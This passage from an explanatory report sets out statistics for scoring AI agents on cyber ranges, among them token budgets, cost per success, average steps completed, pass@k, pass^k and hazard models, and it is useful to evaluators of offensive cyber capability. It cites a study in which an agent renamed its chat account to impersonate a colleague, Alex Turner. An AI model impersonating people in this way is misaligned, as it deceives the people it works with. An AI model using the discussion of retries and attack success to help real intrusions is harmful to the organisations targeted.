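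The other tests gave mixed results. The middle columns of the table below show how much the average score rose when the budget increased from a typical published level to the cap. Where published budgets covered a range, the table uses the upper end. The last column shows how much better the models did with ten short attempts sharing the capped budget than with one long attempt using all of it.

| Test | Typical budget and cap, in tokens | Gain from larger budget | Gain from ten short attempts |
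|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points | 2.8 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points | 18.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points | 6.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points | 2.8 points |
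| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points | 28.3 points |

Larger token budgets do not always raise scores. The clearest example is HealthBench, where increasing the budget more than 600-fold barely changed the score. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and help little when feedback is weak or absent.

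That explanation does not fully account for the results on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents can run code but gained almost nothing from nearly twice the budget. AISI reports that scores on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, so much of the benefit may come before the 16 million tokens at which the table's comparison begins. AISI and Irregular had acknowledged in March that METR's results suggested the gains might not hold for all software tasks.

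Flat curves also depend on the rules for ending a run. McFadyen and colleagues stopped an attempt when a language model judged that at least three successive answers were equivalent. On HealthBench, nearly every attempt ended this way, and very few ran out of tokens. The results show that the models had stopped producing new answers under that scaffold, but a different scaffold might have improved their performance.

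### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator with a budget of 100 million tokens could use them all on one attempt or divide them among ten attempts of 10 million each. On real tasks, this choice affects the chance of at least one success, because an agent usually has to do a certain amount of work before it can succeed at all. The choice would make no difference if the agent had the same chance of success with every token it used.

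In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to succeed at any one task falls within a fairly narrow range on a logarithmic scale. Attempts much shorter than that almost always fail, even when repeated many times. The success rate across a whole set of tasks can still rise smoothly with the token budget, because each increase brings a few more tasks within range.

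On The Last Ones, ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would probably produce no full completions, since no tested model finished with fewer than 30 million. A single attempt of 100 million tokens would give a strong model a chance. Both options use the same number of tokens and cost roughly the same, though the cost can differ because developers charge different prices for text that a model reads and text that it writes.

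Once each attempt is long enough, adding attempts helps more than lengthening them. McFadyen and colleagues calculated that ten short attempts overtook one long attempt at a total budget of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Splitting the budget generally helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, three of the newest did better with one long attempt, although that result comes from only 12 problems.

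Grading errors may explain part of the large gain on HealthBench. A language model graded the answers, and its scores were often well above or below those of two stronger models. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they went in both directions about equally often. Such errors do cancel out in an average, but a group of ten attempts succeeds if any one of them passes. A single error in the agent's favour can therefore turn a failed group into a success, while an error against it has no effect if another attempt passes. A cyber range that checks for flags or files avoids this problem.

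*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) provides further evidence for making several attempts when the total budget is large. The study tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and rated their solutions on the Elo scale, which chess players use to compare strength. Making ten times as many independent attempts and keeping the best adds 400 points on this scale, because the best of the larger group beats the best of the smaller one with odds of 10 to 1. All four systems kept improving as their budgets grew, but the combined results show gains of fewer than 400 points per tenfold increase at the largest budgets, so fresh attempts would have been a better use of those tokens.

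These findings suggest that evaluators should first make each attempt long enough to reach the late steps, then use the remaining tokens for more attempts. McFadyen and colleagues did not include The Last Ones when they compared long and short attempts, so how best to divide the budget for a range of that length is still unknown.

### Cost per success

A model that rarely succeeds may still be useful to an attacker who can afford to keep trying. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* therefore proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. If attempts are independent, this equals the average cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. For example, if each attempt costs $50 and has a 5% chance of success, the expected cost per success is $1,000.

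Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) also argue in *Beyond Success Rate* for taking resource use into account. They consider tests with generous budgets useful but incomplete, because every tool call and data query in practical security work uses up some of the budget.

This invented example shows how the measure changes with the token budget. An evaluator makes 20 attempts at $1 per million tokens. One attempt succeeds after 20 million tokens, five after 40 million and two after 80 million. The other twelve would never succeed, however long they ran. Each attempt stops when it succeeds or reaches its token budget.

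| Cap per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 0 | $200 | None |
| 25 million | 1 | $495 | $495 |
| 50 million | 6 | $920 | $153 |
| 100 million | 8 | $1,580 | $198 |
| 200 million | 8 | $2,780 | $348 |

At first, a larger cap lowers the cost per success because attempts that were close to succeeding can finish. Raising the cap from 25 to 50 million tokens costs another $425 and yields five more successes, or $85 each. Raising it to 100 million costs another $660 and yields two more, or $330 each, which is above the existing average of $153 and so raises it. Beyond 100 million, the extra money only prolongs attempts that will fail anyway. AISI and Irregular also found that the cost per success fell and then rose on their difficult tasks.

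They recommend looking for the lowest point on this curve to avoid wasting money. But the cheapest budget is not necessarily the best for measuring what a model can do. In the example, an evaluator who stopped at 50 million tokens would report a success rate of 30% and miss the 40% that the model reaches at 100 million. The lowest point is more useful for estimating what an attacker would have to spend.

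Even for that purpose, the estimate is uncertain when successes are rare. The $495 figure at 25 million tokens depends on one successful attempt, and without it there would be no figure. Opus 4.6 has no cost per success on The Last Ones because it never finished. The measure also counts only the money spent on failed attempts, but on a defended network a failed attempt might alert the security staff and make the next one harder.

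### Choosing and reporting a budget

Readers often cannot tell what token budget was used for a score. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources on the tests they studied, including developers' reports and public leaderboards, and found that 42 did not state one. They recommend comparing models at equal budgets and publishing scores across a range of budgets, along with the rules on feedback and repeated answers.

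METR notes in its survey that a single score can be enough if the curve levels off early. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model has stopped reaching harder tasks as its budget grows. To confirm that the curve has leveled off, an evaluator still has to run the model past that point, which is expensive on a long range.

Shorter runs may provide some of this information. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. The full evaluation used five runs of up to 50 million tokens on each of 107 tasks. But they also found it hard to predict which new tasks new models will solve, and they expect evaluators to need even longer runs to assess what agents can do.

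## Average steps completed

After fixing the token budget, an evaluator counts the steps completed in each attempt on a range and takes the mean of those counts. Very different sets of attempts can produce the same average.

### Counting by attempt and by step

Two hypothetical agents each make ten attempts at a 32-step route whose steps must be completed in order. Agent E always stops near the middle, completing 15 steps in three attempts, 16 in four and 17 in three. Agent F finishes the route four times, but its other attempts end after 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 6 steps. Each agent completes 160 steps in total, an average of 16 per attempt.

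The same total comes from counting, for every step, how many attempts completed it:

| Step | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| Each of steps 1 to 4 | 10 attempts | 10 attempts |
| Step 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Step 6 | 10 | 7 |
| Each of steps 7 to 15 | 10 | 4 |
| Step 16 | 7 | 4 |
| Step 17 | 3 | 4 |
| Each of steps 18 to 32 | 0 | 4 |

For Agent F, the first four steps contribute 40 completions, the next two contribute 9 and 7, and the remaining 26 contribute 4 each, which again makes 160. The two totals must agree, because an attempt that completes 16 steps adds one to the count for each of steps 1 to 16. Dividing by the number of attempts gives

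average steps completed = R₁ + R₂ + … + R₃₂

where R₁ is the share of attempts that got through step 1, R₂ the share that got through step 2, and so on. Nothing in this derivation requires the steps to be equally hard or independent of one another. It holds even if agents can skip steps, although the shares may then rise from one step to the next instead of only falling.

Survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail, uses the same result. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) gave AI agents up to 20 chances to take a small reward or keep waiting for a larger one. They plotted the share of agents still waiting at each step and used the area under that curve as the average number of steps the agents waited.

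### Where attempts stop

Plotting R₁ to R₃₂ in order shows where attempts ended, which the average does not. Agents E and F both average 16 steps, but Agent E's line stays at 100% up to step 15 and reaches zero at step 18, while Agent F's falls to 40% by step 7 and stays there to the end. An evaluator would therefore study steps 16 to 18 to understand Agent E and steps 5 to 7 to understand Agent F.

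The size of a drop also depends on how many attempts were still going, so survival analysts calculate the hazard, the chance that an attempt fails at a step once it has reached it. Nine of Agent F's attempts reached step 6 and two stopped there, a hazard of 22%. Seven reached step 7 and three stopped there, a hazard of 43%. Estimates for late steps are less certain because few attempts reach them. All four of Agent F's attempts that reached step 32 completed it, but that would happen about 5% of the time even if the true chance of passing were only 47%.

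In the waiting experiment by Bogdanov and colleagues, about 18% of agents failed by taking the small reward at some point. Roughly a third of these, or about 6% of all agents, took it at the start.

Evaluators have published a similar breakdown for a cyber test. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the work of exploiting a software flaw into 16 capabilities, from reaching the flawed code to taking full control, and tests agents on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a table showing on how many of the 41 tasks each model reached each milestone. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached the last milestone on none of them, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20. That table counts different tasks, whereas a similar table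 for a range would count repeated attempts at the same route.

For The Last Ones, AISI plots the average number of steps completed against tokens. Horizontal lines mark milestones in the attack, numbered M1 to M9 according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A shaded band shows the range from the worst attempt to the best.

A line on this chart can flatten at a step where no attempt stopped. AISI reported that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 to step 11 and then stalled, but the line on its chart was an average over ten attempts. It would flatten at step 11 if all ten attempts stopped there, or if five stopped at step 5 and five at step 17. The band would be much wider in the second case, but it would look the same if eight attempts stopped at step 11, one at step 5 and one at step 17.

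The number of attempts being averaged can also change partway along a line. On the April chart, AISI averaged 15 attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 up to 10 million tokens but only 5 beyond that. The line could jump or dip at that point even if no attempt had gained or lost a step, so AISI marked the change with a dashed line.

An attempt may go wrong well before it stops, even if the stopping point is known exactly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs by groups of AI agents working together. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length. The paper also describes an agent that had to get information from a colleague, Alex Turner, over a simulated company's chat. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to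 somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A step count would place that failure at the reply, long after the mistake.

In 72% of the failed runs, evidence against the error had appeared before the run ended, and usually no agent acted on it. A language model did the annotation, and the runs were not cyberattacks, so the exact figures may not apply to a cyber range. But evaluators who find a cluster of attempts ending at step 12 should read the transcripts from well before that step. They should also check the software, because in one set of 58 runs that Wang and colleagues scanned, 26 had ended with a crash caused by the model provider's content filter.

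### What the April averages imply

In AISI's April summary, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, three of which were full completions. The other seven therefore averaged 17.7 steps, or between 17.0 and 18.4 if AISI rounded the 22 to the nearest whole step.

Mythos Preview averaged 6 more steps than Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 and never finished. Most of that lead comes from Mythos Preview's three completed attempts. Its other seven attempts averaged 17.7 steps, 1.7 more than Opus 4.6's average, and the completions raised its overall average by about another 4.3.

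This comparison uses published summaries, not run-level data. It is slightly unfair to Mythos Preview because it sets the model's seven weakest attempts against all ten by Opus 4.6. The seven weakest by Opus 4.6 probably averaged fewer than 16 steps, in which case ordinary attempts improved by more than 1.7 steps.

The average alone would have given little information about the number of completions, because ten attempts with an average that rounds to 22 steps could include anywhere from zero to seven completions.

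### The same chance at every step

A simple model can connect the two figures. Suppose an agent has the same chance p of passing every step, each step is independent, and the first failure ends the attempt. The share of attempts that complete step k is then p multiplied by itself k times, so

completion rate = p³²

average steps completed = p + p² + … + p³² = p(1 − p³²) ÷ (1 − p)

Because p is the only unknown, either figure predicts the other.

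| Known figure | Chance of passing each step | Completion rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of attempts finish | 96.3% | 30% | 18.3 |
| 60% of attempts finish | 98.4% | 60% | 24.9 |
| Average of 16 steps | 95.3% | 22% | 16 |
| Average of 17 steps | 95.8% | 25% | 17 |
| Average of 22 steps | 97.6% | 46% | 22 |

The first two rows correspond to the completion rates of the April and May versions of Mythos Preview. Under this model, the completion rate doubles when the chance of failing at each step falls from 3.7% to 1.6%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) makes the same point about long tasks in general. By its formula, an agent that gets each step right with probability p can complete about ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p) steps before its chance of having made no mistake falls to 50%. That is about 18 steps when p is 96.3% and 43 when it is 98.4%.

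Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which implies a completion rate of about 22% under the model. At that rate, all ten attempts would fail about 9% of the time, so the fact that Opus 4.6 completed none of its ten isn't enough to reject the model. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones and completed one of ten attempts. The model predicts two or three completions, but one or none would occur about 24% of the time.

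Mythos Preview fits less well. Its average of 22 steps implies a completion rate of 46%, but its actual rate was 30%. A 30% completion rate implies that unfinished attempts should average 12.4 steps, but they averaged 17.7. With seven unfinished attempts, an average at least that high would occur by chance only about 6% of the time.

Any one of these gaps could be luck, but they are all in the same direction. Together, the three models finished 4 of 30 attempts, while their averages imply about 9. Attempts apparently tend to fail later than they would if every step were equally risky. The later steps may be harder, or agents may get worse as an attempt goes on. Some attempts may also run out of tokens near the end, which the equal-risk model doesn't account for.

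One hard step would also explain the April figures. Suppose Mythos Preview always completed the first 18 steps, had a 30% chance of passing step 19, and always finished if it passed. It would complete 30% of its attempts, average 22.2 steps, and complete 18 steps in each unfinished attempt. These numbers all match AISI's summary within rounding. But the summary would also fit seven unfinished attempts that stopped after 8, 10, 14, 18, 21, 25 and 28 steps, with no hard step in common.

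The summary doesn't show which of these explanations is right, but a list of where each of the ten attempts stopped probably would, and evaluators could publish it in one line. If every step were equally risky and three attempts finished, at least four of the other seven would stop at the same step only about once in 500 times.

### Ord's half-life and the replies to it

Toby Ord (2025) proposed a model similar to the constant-chance model to explain why AI agents fail at long tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, he reanalysed METR's data on 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering and related fields. In this model, each agent has a roughly constant chance of failing during every minute that a human would need for the task. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time at a day's work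 succeeds a quarter of the time at two days' work. Each agent's half-life is the length of task it completes 50% of the time.

The theory predicts that the length of task an agent completes 80% of the time is 0.32 times (ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5)) the length it completes 50% of the time. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close given the noise in the data. He took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one subtask fails the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

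In Ord's model, the risk of failure accumulates with the time a task takes a human, not with the number of steps. If he is right, an AI is far more likely to fail at a step that takes an expert three hours than at one that takes ten minutes, and the chance of failure would be equal at every step of a range only if the steps took people equally long.

In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on, and declines faster for humans than for AI agents. He based this on a new analysis of METR's data that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. The curve's shape parameter is 1 if the risk of failure is constant, below 1 if it falls and above 1 if it rises. The estimate was below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

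However, a pattern across many tasks may not hold within any one of them, as Ord warned in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose half the tasks in a test have a 1% chance of failure at each step and the other half have a 10% chance. Overall, 5.5% of attempts fail at the first step. By the 20th step, most attempts at the riskier tasks have already failed, and only 2.3% of the remaining attempts fail there. The measured hazard has more than halved, although the chance of failure at each step stayed the same within every task.

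*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curves METR fits can usually be reproduced exactly by a mixture of tasks with constant hazards, and even by tasks in which the hazard rises. No amount of extra data of the same kind would show how the hazard changes within a task. Repeated runs of the same task help because they show how much of the variation comes from differences between tasks. If an agent nearly always solves some tasks and almost never solves others of the same length, a gentle overall decline may simply reflect that mixture.

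Zhao applied this idea to METR's repeated runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older data release, the evidence suggested a rising hazard. That result depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and it disappeared in the newer release when Zhao used only tasks for which METR had timed people. Zhao concludes that researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths.

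Sinha and colleagues did something close to this with a very simple task. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, told them which words to look up, and asked them to keep a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. The researchers then edited the history of earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the more new ones the model made. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected, so the effect may be small in the agents that evaluators now test on ranges.

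*Beyond pass@1* (2026), which compares the constant-chance model with 23,392 attempts by ten AI models, also reports a rising risk, but its evidence is harder to interpret. One of the AI models, Qwen3 30B, succeeded at 75.8% of short tasks, which implies 33% for tasks about four times as long, but it succeeded at only 22%. The paper attributes such shortfalls to errors that are correlated across steps, because an agent that goes wrong tends to persist. But correlation alone would raise the success rate on a strict chain of steps, because if failures cluster in the same attempts, more of the other attempts contain no failure. A simpler explanation would be that the longer tasks have harder steps. The ten-model average also fell only from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, while a single AI model starting at 76.3% would fall to 34% under the constant-chance model.

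A range comes close to what Zhao asks for, since every attempt shows how far the agent got through the same task. But it cannot separate a step's difficulty from its position. Step 20 always comes after the same 19 steps, so a high hazard there could mean that the step is hard or that agents are struggling with a long record of earlier work. Evaluators could find out by starting some fresh attempts at step 20 and giving the agent everything it would need to have learned by then. If agents usually complete the step in those attempts, its difficulty is not the main obstacle.

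### What the average does well

The average can rank models before any of them finishes. No model completed The Last Ones until April 2026, so a chart of completions would have shown no progress from the earliest models to Opus 4.6. Lee and Brumley built ExploitBench for a similar reason. None of the eight publicly available models they tested achieved full control under the standard setup, so a pass-or-fail grade would have given them all zero, although some got much further than others. Kimi K3 later scored 32% on the same test without ever achieving full control.

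The average also reflects how far every attempt got. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps over ten attempts but finished none of them. A model with a true completion rate of 26% would finish none of ten about 5% of the time, so the lack of completions is weak evidence of how capable Opus 4.6 is.

The average is less precise when the attempts vary more. For Agent E, which always stops near the middle, the standard error (the typical error from having only ten attempts) is about 0.3 steps. For Agent F, which either finishes or fails early, it is 4.4 steps, so another ten attempts could easily average 12 or 20. If an evaluator reports only "16 steps" for both agents, readers can't tell that Agent F's average is far less certain.

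The average becomes less useful as models get close to completing every step. In AISI's July 2026 results, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, GPT-5.6 Sol did best, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, and both nearly completed The Last Ones. When so few steps remain, even a large improvement in reliability can raise the average only slightly.

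## Full completions and the best of several attempts

Once a model can finish some of its attempts, evaluators can count completions as well as steps. In April, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of its ten attempts, and four different measures can describe that result:

- The completion rate is the share of attempts that finished, which was 30%.
- pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts finishes.
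- pass^k is the probability that all k attempts finish.
- The best attempt is the one that got furthest, which in this case completed all 32 steps.

When k is 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal the completion rate. As k rises, pass@k goes up and pass^k goes down, so the same ten attempts can give a score near 100% or near 0%, depending on which measure is used.

### Calculating pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an evaluator draws three of the ten attempts at random. There are C(10,3) = 120 ways to choose them. Seven attempts failed, so C(7,3) = 35 of those groups contain only failures. The other 85 groups, or 71%, contain at least one completion. Only one group consists of the three completions, so pass^3 is 1/120, or 0.8%. For n attempts with c completions, the general formulas are

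pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Researchers first used pass@k for tasks such as writing code, where a program can test every answer and one good answer is enough. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer service agents, introduced pass^k for work that an agent must get right every time.

The table applies the formulas to models that made ten attempts at The Last Ones. The results for GPT-5.5 and the newer version of Mythos Preview come from AISI's May report.

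| Completions in ten attempts | Model | pass@3 | pass@5 | pass^3 | Best attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | Unfinished |
| 1 | Kimi K3 | 30% | 50% | 0% | 32 steps |
| 3 | Mythos Preview (April), GPT-5.5 | 71% | 92% | 0.8% | 32 steps |
| 6 | Mythos Preview (May) | 97% | 100% | 17% | 32 steps |

The best attempt is the same for a model that finished once as for one that finished six times.

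The 100% in the last row means only that any five of those ten attempts must include a completion, since only four failed. Five new attempts could still all fail, which would happen about 1% of the time if the true completion rate were 60%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) also distinguishes groups of past attempts from the future attempts whose success they are used to estimate.

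A simpler method puts the observed completion rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^k. For three completions in ten, this gives a pass@3 of 66% instead of 71%. It would be correct if the true rate were known to be 30%, but with an estimated rate the result is too low on average. For example, an agent that succeeds half the time has a true pass@2 of 75%. Two attempts have a 25% chance of producing no successes, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two. The simple method gives 0%, 75% and 100% in those cases, which averages 62.5%. The formula based on groups gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which averages 75%.

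The simple method overestimates pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. With 3 completions in 10 attempts, it gives a 2.7% chance of all three attempts succeeding, instead of 0.8%. The gap narrows with more attempts. With 6 completions in 20, the two results are 2.7% and 1.8%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business workflows, sets out both methods.

Neither method makes up for having few attempts. Mythos Preview's pass@3 would have been 53% with two completions instead of three, and 83% with four. The formulas also work only when k is no larger than n, so an evaluator with a smaller sample has to extrapolate to estimate results for 1,000 attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) addresses that problem for behaviours too rare to appear in a small sample.

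When a test has several tasks, evaluators need to calculate pass@k for each task before averaging. Suppose Agent G always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while Agent H has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both succeed in 50% of their attempts, but pass@5 is 50% for Agent G and 97% for Agent H. A published average, such as Mythos Preview's 29.2% on CyScenarioBench, is therefore not enough to calculate pass@5.

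### Retries and lockouts

How well each measure reflects the risk from an attacker depends on what happens after a failed attempt. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of target. A "non-stateful" target, such as a program on the attacker's own computer, can be reset or copied, so the attacker can retry as often as they like. A "stateful" target, such as a login page that locks an account after several failures, keeps a record of what has happened to it. The paper therefore uses pass@k for non-stateful targets and allows only one attempt at a stateful target.

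They class network exploitation exercises as stateful. By that reasoning, Mythos Preview's 30% completion rate is a better guide to the risk for a monitored company network than its 92% pass@5, although even the 30% was measured on a network without defenders.

Many real cases fall somewhere in between, because defenders notice some failed attempts and miss others. Suppose an attacker keeps trying until he succeeds or loses access. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads to a lockout with probability d, then

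chance of eventual success = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

An attacker who completes 30% of his attempts, and keeps retrying until he succeeds or is locked out, eventually succeeds 81% of the time if one failure in ten leads to a lockout, 46% if half do, and 30% if all do. The Last Ones can't show which of these figures is realistic, because nobody on that network is looking for intruders.

An attacker locked out of one organisation can also try another. A criminal who doesn't care whom he hits could attack ten similar networks once each and expect to take over three, but someone who wants to get into one particular network doesn't have that option.

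pass^k matches a more demanding plan, in which an attacker needs several operations to succeed in a row and loses his access at the first failure. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes it as a pessimistic bound on what a model can do. It is probably more useful for judging legitimate work, such as a company's regular tests of its own security.

METR (2026) points out that an improvement from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than one from 40% to 45%. pass^10, the chance of succeeding ten times in a row, reflects this. It rises from 60% to 90% when an agent's success rate per attempt improves from 95% to 99%, but stays near zero when the rate improves from 40% to 45%. pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, is above 99% at all four rates, so it barely changes in either case.

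### Is the best attempt a good measure of risk?

The argument for counting the best of several attempts is that an attacker may need only one success. Wei and colleagues add that an attacker can usually tell when an attack has worked, because he gains access or gets the information he wanted. He can discard the failures and may have a strong financial reason to keep paying for more attempts. AISI has described pass rates of this kind as the main statistics it reports from pre-release tests of models. In its review of CTF transcripts, the newest model from each of two developers solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts.

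A single success may also be an early sign of what later models will do reliably. Epoch AI argued in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) that if a model can find the right ideas even once, later models are more likely to find them reliably. No model at the time had solved more than 29% of FrontierMath's advanced mathematics problems in a single run, but 57% had been solved at least once by some model. In one example from The Last Ones that fits this argument, the newer version of Mythos Preview doubled the number of completions within weeks.

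Wei and colleagues tested how much an attacker could gain from retries and other cheap improvements. They ran Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a model anyone can download, on 36 CTF tasks from a competition for high school students. A single attempt succeeded 58% of the time. Further attempts raised pass@k, but each added less than the last. With less than $36 of computing, they improved on the single-attempt result by more than 40% in relative terms.

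Having the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure produced the largest gain. It took only one extra step per attempt and worked better than repeating the same attempt. So pass@k can understate the risk from an attacker who learns from failures, even though it overstates the risk from one who gets locked out. The model is old and the tasks are easy by current standards, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of how much models that can finish The Last Ones would improve.

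In another of their experiments, they trained the model on 33 of its own successful attempts. After ten passes through them, it did better on its first attempt at the tasks it had trained on. But its attempts became more alike, retries became less useful, and pass@k fell at larger values of k. The ranking of two versions of a model could therefore depend on which k the evaluator chose.

The main argument against reporting the best attempt is that the score improves with more attempts, even if the model stays the same. A model with a true completion rate of 20% has a 67% chance of finishing the range at least once in five attempts, and a 96% chance in fifteen. Two evaluators who make different numbers of attempts could therefore disagree about whether the same model can finish the range.

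Evaluators have used very different numbers of attempts (k). According to Wei and colleagues, the Cybench researchers used 3, the British and American AI safety institutes used 10 for OpenAI's o1, OpenAI used 12 for o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic used 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a model solves a task in 10% of its attempts, pass@3 is 27%, pass@12 is 72% and pass@30 is 96%. Someone who compared these scores without checking k could mistake a difference in the number of attempts for a large difference in ability.

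Extra attempts also cost money. On The Last Ones, ten full-length attempts by Opus 4.6 would cost about $850. METR suggests treating best-of-n, which means making n attempts and keeping the best, as part of how an evaluator runs the agent. For a best-of-ten score, the fair comparison is then with other systems that use as many tokens as all ten attempts combined.

Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators increase k until the score stops rising, and that they show it has stopped. This works on a large set of tasks, where the score levels off once the model has solved every task it can. It is less helpful on a single range, because pass@k approaches 100% as k grows for any model that can finish at all. Evaluators can avoid the problem by publishing the number of completions and attempts, from which readers can calculate pass@k.

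### Minimum-to-maximum bands

The same problem affects the shaded bands on AISI's charts for The Last Ones, which run from the worst attempt to the best. Suppose an agent is equally likely to stop after 10, 12, 14 or any other even number of steps up to 28. Its true average is 19 steps however many attempts an evaluator makes, but the band tends to widen:

| Attempts | Typical worst attempt | Typical best attempt | Standard error of the average |
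|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.4 steps | 25.6 steps | 2.6 steps |
| 10 | 11.0 | 27.0 | 1.8 |
| 15 | 10.5 | 27.5 | 1.5 |

Running more attempts reduces the standard error of the average, but it widens the band between the worst and best attempts because the agent has more chances to do unusually well or badly. The band is not a confidence interval, which must be calculated separately. A reader who confuses the two would wrongly conclude that fifteen attempts give a less certain average than five.

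On AISI's April chart, the bands for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could narrow at 10 million tokens just because the number of attempts for each model falls from 15 to 5 there. Mythos Preview had ten attempts throughout, so the width of its band at 100 million tokens isn't directly comparable with theirs.

AISI's May report uses shaded bands for two different things, which makes it easier to mistake the range of attempts for statistical uncertainty. On the chart of time horizons, which are the lengths of task that models can complete, the bands show statistical uncertainty, calculated by resampling the tasks and runs 1,000 times. On the chart for The Last Ones, they show the worst and best attempts. The Decoder drew attention to two dashed lines on that chart that mark the best attempts reaching all 32 steps. Those lines show that complete takeovers happened, but not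 how often.

When several attempts finish, evaluators may also single out the fastest, as AISI did for Zero Energy. The fastest time tends to fall as more attempts finish, so it needs the same caution as the largest number of steps.

### When attempts affect one another

The formulas for pass@k and pass^k assume that one attempt doesn't affect another. Wang and colleagues note that this holds only if earlier attempts leave the environment unchanged for later ones.

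In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, describe retesting capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges with Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. They saw one AI model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made. A success like this is the combined result of both models, and the second model's time alone would understate how long it took.

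On a range, leftover progress could distort the results of every later attempt. If the first attempt ended at step 10 and nobody restored the network, the next could begin with ten steps already done. After ten attempts, the best result would reflect the combined progress of all ten. To prevent this, evaluators can restore the whole network to the same starting state before each attempt. Sperisen and colleagues also regard this kind of piggybacking as a danger in real networks, because an organisation that has only partly cleaned up after an intrusion may leave some of the next attacker's work already done.

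Attempts can also succeed or fail for the same reason even when earlier ones leave nothing behind. If a software fault makes a range impossible to finish on 70% of days, and an agent always finishes on the other days, its long-run completion rate is 30%, but all the attempts on any one day succeed or fail together. The probability that at least one of five attempts on the same day succeeds is therefore 30%, whereas it would be 83% if the attempts were independent. The probability that all five succeed is also 30%, instead of 0.2%. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that correlations between runs often make pass^k differ from the value calculated by assuming independence.

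When an attacker learns from failures, later attempts depend on earlier ones. Wei and colleagues had their model rewrite its instructions after each failure, so they could not use the usual formula for pass@k, which assumes independent attempts. They instead recorded whether any of the first k rounds had succeeded.

### What zero successes can rule out

With no completions, the formula gives a pass@k of 0% for every k, and the usual standard error formula also gives zero. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* cautions that this doesn't prove the true rate is zero. Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its attempts at The Last Ones, but a model that finishes 10% of the time would also fail ten out of ten about a third of the time.

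To find out what ten failures can rule out, an evaluator looks for the completion rate at which they would be surprising. If the true rate is p, ten independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^10. This equals 5% when p is 26%. Higher rates would produce ten failures less than 5% of the time, so 26% is the one-sided 95% upper bound. The bound falls slowly as the number of failed attempts grows:

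| Failed attempts, with no successes | Upper bound on the completion rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |

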